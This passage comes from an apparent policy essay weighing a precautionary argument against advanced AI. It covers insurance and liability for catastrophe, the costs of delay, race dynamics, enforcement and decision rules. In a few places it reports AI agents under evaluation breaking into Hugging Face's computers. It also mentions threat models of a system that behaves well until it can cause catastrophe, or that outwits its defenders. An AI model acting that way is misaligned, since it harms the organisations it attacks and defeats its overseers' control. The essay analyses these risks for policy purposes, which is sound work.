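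There is some evidence that shared dependence is less dangerous than this suggests. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. Insured losses were between $400 million and $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in premiums. The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some AI claims and a specialist market will grow, as it did for cybercrime. They may well be right about ordinary business losses. But the CrowdStrike crash was an accident that engineers could fix, and the faulty update did not spread itself to other computers.

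### Uninsured but acceptable, insured but intolerable

The exclusions of 2026 are poor evidence for premise 4. CSIS traces them to a lack of data and a rush of lawsuits, and insurers also have reason to be wary because losses vary so widely. Losses from false AI-generated content have ranged from 812 Canadian dollars, for bad advice from an airline's chatbot, to $25 million, in a fraud that used deepfaked executives. An insurer who can't set a premium for that range will decline to cover AI whether or not it could cause a catastrophe.

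The availability of cover is also weak evidence of where harm is occurring. In a companion paper, Leung and colleagues matched their threats with 3,054 reported AI incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products advertised cover for model drift, in which a system gets worse as the world changes, but none of the incidents involved it. Only three advertised cover for deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Drift may still cause losses that nobody reports, but insurers seem to be offering cover for what they can measure and sell.

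A risk can also be insurable and still be unacceptable. Life insurers coped with COVID-19, which killed millions of people, but that doesn't justify a laboratory taking a chance on releasing a virus, even if it is well insured. Insurance can make some dangers worse, too. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff found that insurers who reimbursed victims of cyberattacks for ransoms arguably helped to finance the attackers.

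Insurability cannot show whether a risk of human extinction is acceptable. An insurer that sold a policy against extinction would never have to pay a claim, so the cover would cost nothing to provide, however likely extinction was. Even for smaller disasters, an insurer with $10 billion can lose only $10 billion. A $20 billion catastrophe and a $20 trillion one would both bankrupt it, so it has no financial reason to care which happens. Insurers' decisions, which Beck uses as evidence, are therefore least informative about the dangers that matter most to the six-premise argument.

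Premise 4 is still true of those dangers, but for simpler reasons than the state of the insurance market. Nobody could pay the victims of extinction, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to make anyone pay. Premise 4 is also true of a pandemic that killed 50 million people. At the £1 million per death that British regulators used in 2001, the bill would be £50 trillion, more than half of what the world produces in a year.

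This rules out the common defence of risky activities that companies may take risks as long as they pay for the damage. It also means that nobody can rely on lawsuits after the event to keep developers careful. It doesn't follow that governments should stop AI development, because they permit other things that could cause damage nobody could pay for, including some research on dangerous pathogens.

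### What insurance and liability could repair

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it couldn't pay what a court would award against it. Suppose a developer with $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could halve that chance by spending $2 billion on safety. The measure is a bargain for everyone else and a bad deal for the developer:

Expected harm avoided: 0.005 × $1 trillion = $5 billion

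Expected saving to the developer: 0.005 × $100 billion = $0.5 billion

Most proposals for insuring AI try to close this gap, and they differ in which condition of insurability they repair.

**Compulsory cover** addresses the lack of demand. Developers who expect to go bankrupt in a catastrophe have little reason to insure against one. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules like those for nuclear power. Only the developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophic accidents, even if they had not been careless, and their total liability would be capped. They would have to insure that liability. His 2025 article specifies cover of at least $2 billion for a few leading developers, with no exclusions for biological weapons or failures of critical infrastructure, and no captives. From talking to insurers, he expects that a few might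 sell a few hundred million dollars of cover at an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit, and that the market would probably fail well before $2 billion. Even at 10%, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, which the largest developers could afford.

A $2 billion policy would pay for only 0.2% of a trillion-dollar loss. Trout hopes that an insurer with that much at stake would inspect developers closely and make them improve, as American Nuclear Insurers does with reactors. Schwarcz and Wolff are doubtful, because cyber insurers mostly competed on price and did little to make their customers more secure. Trout accepts that judging each company's technology would be hard, but replies that insurers could at least charge more to companies operating on a larger scale.

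**A developers' mutual**, a customer-owned insurer, would mainly help with information asymmetry. Nearly everyone who understands the most advanced models works for the developers, who could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do. Each member would also have a reason to monitor the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. If developers refused to set up a mutual, Trout would have the government force insurers into a pool instead. Neither arrangement would do much to make losses independent of each other. Five developers are far too few for the averaging that makes losses across 10,000 policies predictable, and if they use similar methods, they may have similar accidents.

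**Catastrophe bonds** bring in more capital. Investors lend money at a high rate of interest, but lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Pension funds and other investors have much more money than insurers, so these bonds could raise the largest loss the market can bear. But a bond needs a trigger that everyone can verify, such as wind speed at a given place for a hurricane. For AI, the trigger might be the failure of a major provider's systems. A provider can be offline for a day without much harm to anyone, so bondholders could lose their money when there was no catastrophe. A model can also do terrible damage while working normally, in which case bondholders could keep their money despite the catastrophe.

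A state backstop can cover losses that are too large for any private investor. CSIS recommends a layered version based on the Price-Anderson Act. Trout and colleagues suggest that private insurers cover about the first $500 million and an industry fund cover tens of billions more, with the government paying only for losses above that. Congress would have to define a qualifying event in advance to avoid disputes like the one between the drug company Merck and its insurers, who argued for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a 2017 cyberattack and settled the $1.4 billion case only in 2024. Leung and colleagues expect a backstop to come last, because no AI failure has yet been bad enough to force governments to act.

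Free government cover would make developers less careful. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) therefore proposes charging them a compulsory fee based on the risk they create, including the risk of extinction, and spending the money on safety research. Officials would set the fee by surveying experts, using a scoring method that rewards honest answers. The main difficulty is that even honest forecasters can disagree widely. In 2023, the worried forecasters put the odds at 20% and the sceptical ones at 0.12%. For a $1 trillion loss, the total fee would be $200 billion at the first figure and $1.2 billion at the second. Repairing premise 4 in this way therefore requires a probability that, according to premise 2, nobody has.

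**Punitive damages for near misses** are the proposal of the law professor Gabriel Weil, who set it out in 2024. They would compensate nobody for a catastrophe. The aim is to make developers pay for the risk while they and the courts still exist. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a water company's computers and does $10 million of damage before anyone stops it, and that one in a thousand such incidents would turn into the $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example could pay only $100 billion of that, so the court would add

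1/1,000 × $900 billion = $900 million

to the ordinary damages. After that, the $2 billion safety measure would look much more attractive to the developer.

The Hugging Face break-in is the kind of case Weil has in mind. OpenAI's agents took no customer data, so ordinary damages might be small compared with the risk the incident revealed. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million of computing power for defending others, but OpenAI had not agreed by August 2026. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's plan would need a change in the law. Judges or juries would also have to decide how close an incident came to catastrophe and how bad the catastrophe would have been. If they valued human extinction at Posner's minimum of $600 trillion instead of $1 trillion, the damages for one near miss would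 be almost $600 billion and would bankrupt the developer at once. The plan also would not deter a system that behaved well until it was able to cause a catastrophe, because there would be no earlier near miss for a court to punish.

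## The costs and dangers of holding AI back

If nobody could repair the damage from an AI catastrophe, governments have a reason to look for an option that avoids it altogether. Premise 5 is that they can do this by holding development back, and that the worst that could happen as a result is tolerable. But people can also die because of restraint, which is easy to miss because not building something looks like doing nothing. The best-known objection to precaution starts from these deaths.

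### Sunstein's paralysis objection

Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, argues that a strong precautionary principle, such as the one in the Wingspread Statement, forbids every option, including inaction. One of his examples is an American plan to cut the limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six lives annually or more than 100. But regulation that costs money makes people poorer, and poorer people tend to die younger. Estimates of how much regulatory spending leads to one extra death range from $7 million to $50 million, so the new limit could also kill between

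$200 million / $50 million = 4 people

and

$200 million / $7 million ≈ 29 people a year.

Higher water bills might also push some households onto private wells, where the water contains more arsenic. A regulator who must avoid every possible death can neither tighten the arsenic limit nor leave it unchanged.

Sunstein finds the same problem in many other areas of policy. Long drug trials keep dangerous medicines off the market, but they also keep good medicines from people who need them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more coal. He thinks people overlook these costs partly because they feel a loss more strongly than missing out on a benefit.

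This is a good objection to a rule that any possible harm can trigger. It is much weaker against a rule that applies only to catastrophes, because one option may risk catastrophe when another does not. Sunstein concedes that the risks on one side can be far greater. He adds that anyone who says so has started to weigh risks against each other, which is what he wanted regulators to do.

Supporters of precaution can accept that. They usually reply that the principle also applies to precautions themselves, and may still favour one side when applied to both. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* takes this approach to nuclear power. In the early 1990s, opponents of reactors argued that no benefit could justify the risk of an accident. The OECD asks whether climate change has since made giving up nuclear power the reckless choice. Premise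 5 has to pass the same test.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The most obvious drawback of restraint is that people lose the benefits AI would have brought. Bostrom's simplest calculation counted only the years of life they might gain. *The AI Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2024), also counts living standards. In the 2023 working-paper version, a planner must decide whether to launch an AI that will either kill everyone immediately, with probability *x*, or make the economy grow much faster.

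The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. In Jones's middle case, a person's well-being in a year is

u = 7 − 1/c,

where c is consumption and the American average today is 1. Well-being is therefore 6 today, and being dead counts as 0. Jones picked the 7 to match evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what they consume in a year. However rich people become, their well-being never gets above 7.

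Suppose consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and by 10% with it. The planner discounts the future by 2% a year, half of which allows for people dying. Under that discount rate, a constant 7 a year is worth 7/0.02 in total, and the 1/c part shrinks faster the faster the economy grows:

Without AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

With AI: 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) ≈ 341.7

The launch is worthwhile if (1 − *x*) × 341.7 > 325, that is, if the risk *x* is below 4.9%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich overnight, the limit would rise only to 7.1%.

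Medicine makes a much bigger difference. If AI also halves the death rate, from 1% a year to 0.5%, the total with AI becomes

7/0.015 − 1/(0.015 + 0.10) ≈ 458,

and the planner should accept any risk up to 29%. Extra years of life, unlike extra money, don't lose their value as people accumulate more of them.

These limits depend on the assumptions. If extra money loses its value more slowly as people get richer, so that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, the 4.9% becomes about 35%. If it loses value faster, the figure can drop to 1.9%. For someone who lives on half the American average, the same calculation gives 10% instead of 4.9%, so the poor lose more from restraint than the rich do.

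Like Bostrom's, Jones's model gives no extra weight to everyone dying together, although Jones notes that many people would want to give it more, which could lower the limits. The model also compares launching now with never launching, but he acknowledges that waiting might be better if the risk can be reduced. His figures can be used to estimate the loss from waiting. Launching a year later, with the same medical benefits, lowers the total from 458 to about 455, or 0.6%. With a 10% risk of extinction from launching today, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk below about 9.4%. Never launching would reduce the total by 29%.

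A short delay therefore does little harm in this model, but a permanent ban would be very harmful if AI would have extended people's lives. Large benefits do not justify spending less on safety. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Jones has since estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1% of GDP every year on averting catastrophic risk from AI.

### When delay buys knowledge

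In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that waiting can be valuable even to somebody who doesn't mind taking risks. It is valuable when one of the choices is irreversible and better information is on the way. They were writing about building on unspoilt land, but publishing a model's weights is similar, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose publication would earn £1 billion in the first year. After that it would bring benefits of £10 billion if the model is harmless, which has a probability of 60%, and losses of £12 billion if it is dangerous. The developer can publish now, or spend the year on tests that will settle the question:

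Publish now: £1bn + (0.6 × £10bn) − (0.4 × £12bn) = £2.2bn

Test first, and publish only if harmless: 0.6 × £10bn = £6bn

Waiting is better than publishing at once by £3.8 billion, though publishing at once also looks like a good bet on its own. The advantage of waiting disappears if the tests reveal nothing, because the developer then faces the same gamble a year later and has lost £1 billion.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, cites three conditions that a delay must meet to keep an option open: a credible right to go ahead later, limited losses in the meantime and a real decision to make at the end. A moratorium that no later government could lift would fail the first condition, and so would a pause during which a rival took over the market.

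Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply the idea to a technology that spreads through a whole economy. It raises growth but may prove to have disastrous uses, and some industries that have adopted it by then will be unable to go back. Jones's planner gains nothing by waiting because the risk never changes, whereas theirs learns as time passes. In their worked example, the chance that a disaster is coming starts at 20%, and a disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* years without one, the chance that it is still to come is

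0.2e^(−t/20) / (0.2e^(−t/20) + 0.8).

This is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy starts with the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and expands as people grow more confident. Every industry should have adopted the technology after about 40 years if it raises annual growth from 2% to 2.6%, and after almost 60 years if it raises growth to 3.8%. The more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because, in the model, its damage grows with its abilities. Companies left to themselves would adopt it faster, since they pay for only part of the damage.

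The result depends on the assumption that people are equally likely to discover a potential disaster whether every industry uses the technology or none does. That may be roughly right for fraud or disinformation, because criminals will discover those uses anyway. It is wrong for loss of control over a system that nobody has built, because forty years without the system would provide no evidence about whether it is safe. The model is therefore a better argument for adopting existing AI slowly than for halting the development of new AI.

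The economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, makes the opposite assumption, that people discover harm only by using the technology. Suppose its use brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, with a 30% chance that it also does damage of 4 each time. The expected result for one period is

1 − (0.3 × 4) = −0.2,

so a regulator who expected to learn nothing would say no. But if one period of full use reveals the truth, and people can stop, the regulator can allow the technology once and continue only if it is harmless:

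−0.2 + (0.7 × 1) = 0.5.

Here uncertainty is a reason to go ahead. If people can't stop, the regulator must accept the damage in both periods, and the total is −0.4.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which researchers find the harm before anyone adopts the technology. This works well for medicines and building materials, but less well where the harm depends on how people react, as with a social media algorithm that looks harmless in a short trial.

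Delaying a release is more informative for some potential AI catastrophes than for others. Testers can find out before release whether a model helps a novice plan a biological weapon, so a delay for testing provides useful knowledge. A gradual loss of human influence would come from the way millions of people and organisations use AI together, which no laboratory can reproduce, so limited and reversible use would reveal more than waiting. Loss of control is the hardest case because learning through use could be fatal, and tests on today's systems may not hold for more capable ones. A delay then helps only to the extent that safety researchers make progress during it.

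Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, works out how much that would have to be. He models the 18 months that the AI Futures Project expects between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the project's worked example has a 75% chance of catastrophe in that period. A regulator wants to keep the risk to around 1% a month without delaying any advance by more than a year, in case a rival catches up. To stay under the limit, safety research has to make the final system about 57 times less dangerous, or halve its risk nearly six times. That would take at least 17.2 months at the assumed rate of progress, even if all of the developer's computing power went to safety. Development can last 30 months at most, so the regulator can't keep both promises unless safety research is at least

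17.2 / 30 ≈ 57%

as productive as assumed. One schedule that works if productivity is slightly above that minimum leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. It costs customers 13% of the value of AI services over five years.

Going from 75% to 8% would be well worth a year's delay, but both numbers are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how much a month of research improves safety. Gan also points out that a pause doesn't make existing systems safe. If the systems already running carry a 1% risk each month, a year's pause still carries a risk of about 11%.

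Some economists go further and argue that faster development can reduce the total risk by shortening the wait for technology that makes people safe. This is a serious problem for premise 5, because a halt that leaves dangerous systems in use has the same worst case as continuing development.

### If only the leader slows down

Gan's one-year limit comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that the country leading the international AI race is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. A longer pause could let someone less careful take the lead in building the most advanced systems.

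Whether that makes the pause a mistake depends on how much less careful the rival is. Suppose the leader would run a 10% risk of catastrophe by launching now and a 6% risk after a pause, while the rival would run a 20% risk. If the rival gets there first with probability *q*, the pause reduces the overall risk as long as

6% × (1 − *q*) + 20% × *q* < 10%, or *q* < 29%.

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader is today, the pause helps at any *q* below 100%. So people who use the race as an argument against all restraint are assuming that the rival would both probably win and be much more reckless.

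Most measurements of the lead in late 2026 concern hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. In July it put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes a later test on three simulated computer networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so the gap had roughly held.

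Other figures make the gap look larger. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Moonshot's previous model scored 32.2% in a British and American assessment, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. Both results can be right, because scores are rising so fast that a model can be far behind on points but only months behind in time. The gap may also widen to as much as nine months, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, as the United States tightens chip controls and cracks down on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one).

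A regulator would want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which none of these figures directly measures. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) take up this question in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. Chinese developers have their own chips, researchers and data, but they also benefit from American progress through smuggled chips, espionage and distillation. If the leaders stopped improving their models, Chinese developers would soon have nothing new to distill, and a six-month lead might last well over six months. A leader that speeds up to stay ahead also gives its rivals better models to imitate.

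### Power over AI and the power to police it

The risk of displacement is a good reason to prefer an agreement among all the leading developers to a halt by one of them. But someone has to enforce an agreement, and Gan's list of what inspectors would need to see shows how much access that would require. For a complete pause on research, they would have to confirm that no computer is training or improving a model. If developers had to reserve a minimum share of their computing power for safety, inspectors would have to check how each company classifies its work. Under a monthly limit on catastrophic risk, outside assessors would have to judge the risk itself. The enforcers would know a great deal about the most powerful AI systems and could have a say in who is allowed to build them.

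Exemptions are more dangerous than inspections. A government that banned private development but continued its own military programme would give itself a monopoly. A licensing system could similarly leave the field to two or three large companies if smaller ones couldn't afford to comply. In the worst case, the people with the exemption would use their AI to take power permanently, and that loss of self-government is one of the outcomes the six-premise argument is meant to prevent.

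Unrestricted development could also concentrate power. Few companies can afford to train the most advanced models, and one that got far enough ahead could use its AI to extend the lead. The risk of concentrated power therefore matters when designing restrictions, but it is not a general argument for developing AI at full speed. A ban without exemptions, for example, would not create a monopoly, though it would still need inspectors.

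How intrusive they must be depends largely on how long the ban lasts. As long as advanced AI requires enormous data centres, inspectors can concentrate on a limited number of buildings that are hard to hide. But suppose the computing power needed for a given capability halves every year. After ten years it would be

1/2¹⁰ ≈ 1/1,000

of what it was, and inspectors would have to keep track of vastly more computers, many of them in ordinary businesses. A permanent ban might eventually require surveillance that most people would find intolerable.

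Premise 5 is most convincing for a time-limited delay that includes the leading developers, exempts nobody, and also restricts the most dangerous existing systems. It is least convincing for a halt by one country or an indefinite ban. The conclusion of the six-premise argument is closer to an indefinite ban, because it sets no deadline for developers to prove safety.

### Resilience instead of restraint

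Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject extinction estimates as a basis for policy, propose an alternative with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three accept that AI will transform society, and they expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore think it will not be enough to keep such models out of the wrong hands or to make every model well behaved. They want a broad range of defences and call resilience the most neglected of them.

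It is an attractive proposal for anyone who accepts premise 2. A hospital that can keep working without its computers is safer whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or none at all. Nobody needs a probability of extinction to see that this is worth paying for, and nobody has to police the world's data centres. The idea has attracted serious money. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*

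Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing down can buy useful time, but they object when preserving the status quo becomes the goal, as in resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. They also argue that clinical trials will still take years even if AI speeds up drug discovery, so reformers should work on making trials faster. If new drugs would only have waited for trials, a year's pause in AI development would lead to fewer deaths than Jones's figures suggest.

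Michael Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, opposes comprehensive new AI laws for a different reason. He argues that AI is a tool with separate uses in defence, commerce, communications and medicine, and that existing law, with some changes, can deal with each of them. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a former competition regulator with very different politics, have both said that existing law already covers companies whose AI is dangerous. Lind is most persuasive about expertise. A medical regulator already knows how to recognise a harmful diagnosis, but a new agency set up in a panic would have to write rules for kinds of accident that nobody has seen.

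People who favour prohibition answer that lawsuits and recovery plans are useful only if there are survivors to use them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that people would get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence. Better-protected hospitals and power stations would help in a pandemic or a wave of cyberattacks, but they might only slow down a system that could outwit everyone defending them. This reply is persuasive only if there is a strong case that such a system is coming.

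Supporters of a ban have more evidence against Lind. Industry-specific laws mostly apply once a product is in use, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under evaluation at OpenAI. Lind could fairly say that breaking into computers is already a crime, but that did not prevent the break-in.

Resilience also takes time to build. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that operators of critical infrastructure in the United States are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect against the risks. AISI estimated in July that defenders have four to seven months between when a new hacking capability first appears and when it reaches a model that anyone can download and strip of its safeguards. If the leading developer delayed its next model by three months and the followers kept to their schedule, defenders would lose three months of that warning. If every developer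 slowed down, defenders would have longer to prepare. People who would rather rely on resilience than on restraint therefore also have a reason to want a slower pace, provided that the followers slow down too.

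## Decision rules for choosing without probabilities

A government that accepted the first five premises would still need a rule for choosing between its options. Premise 6 is that it should choose based on the worst case. Decision theorists have proposed several rules of this kind, and a small table can show how they work and where they lead to different choices.

### Maximin and minimax regret

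Suppose a government can either let developers proceed with advanced AI or make them hold back, and the technology will turn out to be either dangerous or benign. Each outcome gets a number for how good it is, with life without advanced AI counting as 0.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | −1,000 | +100 |
| Restrain | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, only the worst outcomes count. Proceeding could lead to −1,000 and restraint can't lead to anything below 0, so the government restrains.

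*Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between what people get and the best they could have had in the same circumstances. If AI is dangerous, a government that proceeded has a regret of 1,000. If AI is benign, a government that held back has a regret of 100. Proceeding could cause the larger regret, so this rule also leads to restraint.

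Neither rule uses a probability. Somebody who had one, *p*, for the chance that AI is dangerous could work out the expected value of proceeding:

−1,000*p* + 100(1 − *p*) = 100 − 1,100*p*.

This is above 0, the value of restraint, when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9%.

Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes. If the benefit of benign AI rose from 100 to a million, a government using maximin would still hold back. Minimax regret requires numbers because it compares the sizes of the gaps between outcomes. In this example, it would lead the government to proceed once the benefit exceeded 1,000.

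The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits people forgo. Hansson (1997), in *The Limits of Precaution*, treats maximin as the formal version of precaution. The two rules can conflict, as they do in Hansson's example of a dying lake. Suppose the death of the lake counts as −12, and a chemical that might save it does harm of −5 to animals that drink there. If the chemical is added and fails, the total is −17. Doing nothing can't be worse than −12, so maximin means leaving the lake alone. But that risks a regret of 7 if the chemical would have worked, while adding it risks a regret of at most 5, so minimax regret means adding it. Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that a principle including both rules would give contradictory advice.

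### Adding a rival to the table

The table assumes that nobody builds advanced AI if the government holds back. Suppose instead that a less careful rival might build a dangerous system whatever the government does, and that the catastrophe would be slightly worse if the rival built it first.

| | AI is dangerous | AI is benign | A less careful rival builds it | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
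| Proceed | −1,000 | +100 | −1,000 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Restrain | 0 | 0 | −1,100 | −1,100 | 100 |

A government that follows maximin now proceeds, because −1,000 is better than −1,100. It would also proceed if restraint led to −1,001. A government that follows minimax regret still holds back, because holding back is only 100 worse than proceeding if there is a rival, while proceeding is 1,000 worse than holding back if there isn't. It would proceed only if restraint led to something worse than −2,000.

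Expected value gives a more informative answer. Proceeding is better by 100 both when AI is benign and when the rival builds it, so the break-even point is still 1/11, or about 9%. But it now applies only to the chance of a catastrophe that restraint would prevent. A government that put the total chance of catastrophe at 20%, and thought restraint would prevent only a quarter of it, should proceed, because 5% is below the break-even point.

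Other cautious rules also run into trouble. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, counts the Hurwicz criterion among them, at least in certain settings. This criterion ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best outcomes. Without the rival, any weight above 9% on the worst outcome favors restraint. With the rival, proceeding has a better worst outcome (−1,000 against −1,100) and a better best outcome (+100 against 0), so it ranks higher whatever the weights are. A rule formulated by the philosopher Martin Peterson excludes any option with some chance of an outcome below a fixed limit. If the limit is −900, the rule allows only restraint when there is no rival, and excludes every option when there is one.

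The maximin verdict can depend on which states of the world someone lists. A supporter of AI development who adds a reckless rival reverses it, and an opponent can reverse it again by adding a war that starts because the government proceeded. Hansson concludes that people have to leave out far-fetched scenarios, that it is hard to find a principled cutoff, and that precaution has to apply symmetrically. An opponent who lists a loss of control because it has a plausible mechanism must let the other side list a reckless rival on the same grounds.

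People may be unable to list every state that matters. The economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin think this can favour caution when people understand one option much better than the other. They argue that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the harm from the less familiar option. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) restates this argument formally. In the table without the rival, if the chance of danger is 5%, proceeding has an expected value of 45. If people reserve a tenth of the weight for outcomes they haven't thought of, the advantage of proceeding shrinks to 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Restraint is the better choice if proceeding would be more than 405 worse than restraint when a surprise comes, since 0.1 × 405 = 40.5.

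This correction is sensible, but it requires assigning a weight and a size to outcomes nobody has imagined. It also works only if surprises from AI are mostly bad, which people who expect unforeseen cures would dispute.

### Gardiner's conditions

Few people defend maximin as a rule for every choice. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin requires taking the first option because its worst outcome is better. But if each option has a 99% chance of its better outcome, the first option yields 6.99 on average and the second yields 14.9. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) says the rule is in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" but can be attractive when regulators cannot assign probabilities.

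Gardiner would use maximin only when people lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum it guarantees, and could realistically face unacceptable outcomes if they chose anything else.

For human extinction, the condition about probabilities is largely met. The table's break-even point of 9% lies between the 2023 estimates of the worried and the sceptical forecasters. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) includes AI among the problems where probabilities may be missing. Sunstein describes his closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help" from decision theorists, so he doesn't regard the lack of probabilities as a simple argument for maximin.

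According to the philosopher Hopster, everyone who works on the precautionary principle seems to agree that it should apply only to realistic threats. A pandemic started with AI's help meets this condition more easily than a permanent loss of control over AI does. But the threat from a less careful rival is also realistic, since the leading developers are probably only months ahead.

Extinction is clearly an unacceptable outcome. Gardiner takes the conditions from Rawls, who also requires the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable. Restraint meets this requirement in the table without the rival, where the minimum is 0. With the rival, the best minimum is −1,000, which is itself a catastrophe, so Gardiner's version of maximin doesn't apply there. A developer therefore can't use it to argue for racing. It doesn't support restraint either, so a government in that position has to decide some other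 way.

### The gains people would give up

The condition about gains is the hardest one for AI to meet. Gardiner's everyday example is insurance, where a homeowner pays a modest premium and loses little if the house never burns down. His main example is climate change, where the cost of caution also looks bearable. Gardiner (2004), in *Ethics and Global Climate Change*, quotes the economist Thomas Schelling on an estimate that cutting emissions would permanently cost 2% of national income. Americans' incomes would then double by 2062 instead of 2060.

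Holding back AI could cause far greater losses. In Jones's model, never launching it could lower total well-being by 29%. Someone dying of a disease that AI might cure could hardly say they care little about gains above the minimum, because for them the minimum is death.

The economist Jonathan Aldred instead takes the condition to be met if people think some outcomes are so bad that no gain could make up for them. This works well when the gain is money, since many people would refuse to risk extinction to become ten times richer. It works less well when the gain is lives saved, because then either choice could lead to deaths. Someone can still hold that human extinction is a different kind of loss from any number of individual deaths, but that is a substantial moral claim, and people who reject it will find the condition unmet.

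A short delay, provided it prevents the catastrophe, comes much closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions than the open-ended restriction in the six-premise argument does. In Jones's model, the loss from a one-year delay is only 0.6%, so a government could care little about that loss without being indifferent to people who need new medicines.

Steel objects more generally that Gardiner's conditions make the choice too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, nearly every sensible rule will favour it. Maximin, minimax regret and expected value with equal probabilities all favour restraint in the table without the rival, so that case doesn't help us choose between them when restraint requires giving up a lot or might fail. *There is no core to precaution* goes further and rejects the search for one underlying rule, arguing that a range of precautionary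 practices in navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's principle does.

Even climate change may not be as easy a case as Gardiner assumes. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, note that Rawls imagined a single choice between two well-defined societies. Real governments have no such choice, because nobody knows in enough detail what a working carbon-free energy system for the whole world would look like. A country that cuts emissions quickly may also drive its industries abroad, or its voters may elect a government that abandons the policy. In the AI table, "restrain" could likewise mean a year of extra tests or a permanent worldwide ban, which have different costs and worst cases.

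### Steel's test applied to a licence and a ban

Steel keeps the idea that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction but replaces maximin with a requirement that precautions be *proportional*, which means consistent and efficient. *Consistency* requires that the rule used to justify a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires preferring less costly precautions among those that are consistent.

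Steel's argument about climate change shows how consistency works. He thinks climate change could be catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severe harm. An effective carbon tax would lower world output in 2050 by an estimated 1% to 3.5%, and he sees little reason to think that would be an economic catastrophe. A rule against causing catastrophes can therefore support the tax without also forbidding it.

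For AI, a regulator might adopt the rule that if an activity could plausibly cost many millions of lives, the government must take a precaution that prevents those deaths. The precaution could be a total ban, or a licensing system under which no developer may train or release a highly capable model until it has passed outside tests. To check that these precautions are consistent with the rule, the regulator must ask whether either could itself cost many millions of lives.

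About 62 million people die every year. Suppose AI led to medicines that prevented 2% of those deaths, or about 1.2 million a year. If the licence delayed these medicines by six months, about 600,000 people would die whom the medicines could have saved. That is a terrible loss, but it is below the threshold. A ban that delayed them by ten years would lead to about 12 million deaths, so the rule that justified the ban would also forbid it. The 2% is only an illustration. At 20%, the licence would lead to about 6 million deaths, and the rule would forbid it too.

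A supporter of the ban could reply that failing to save people is not the same as harming them. Steel rejects a similar defence of precaution, arguing that a government acts when it enacts a regulation.

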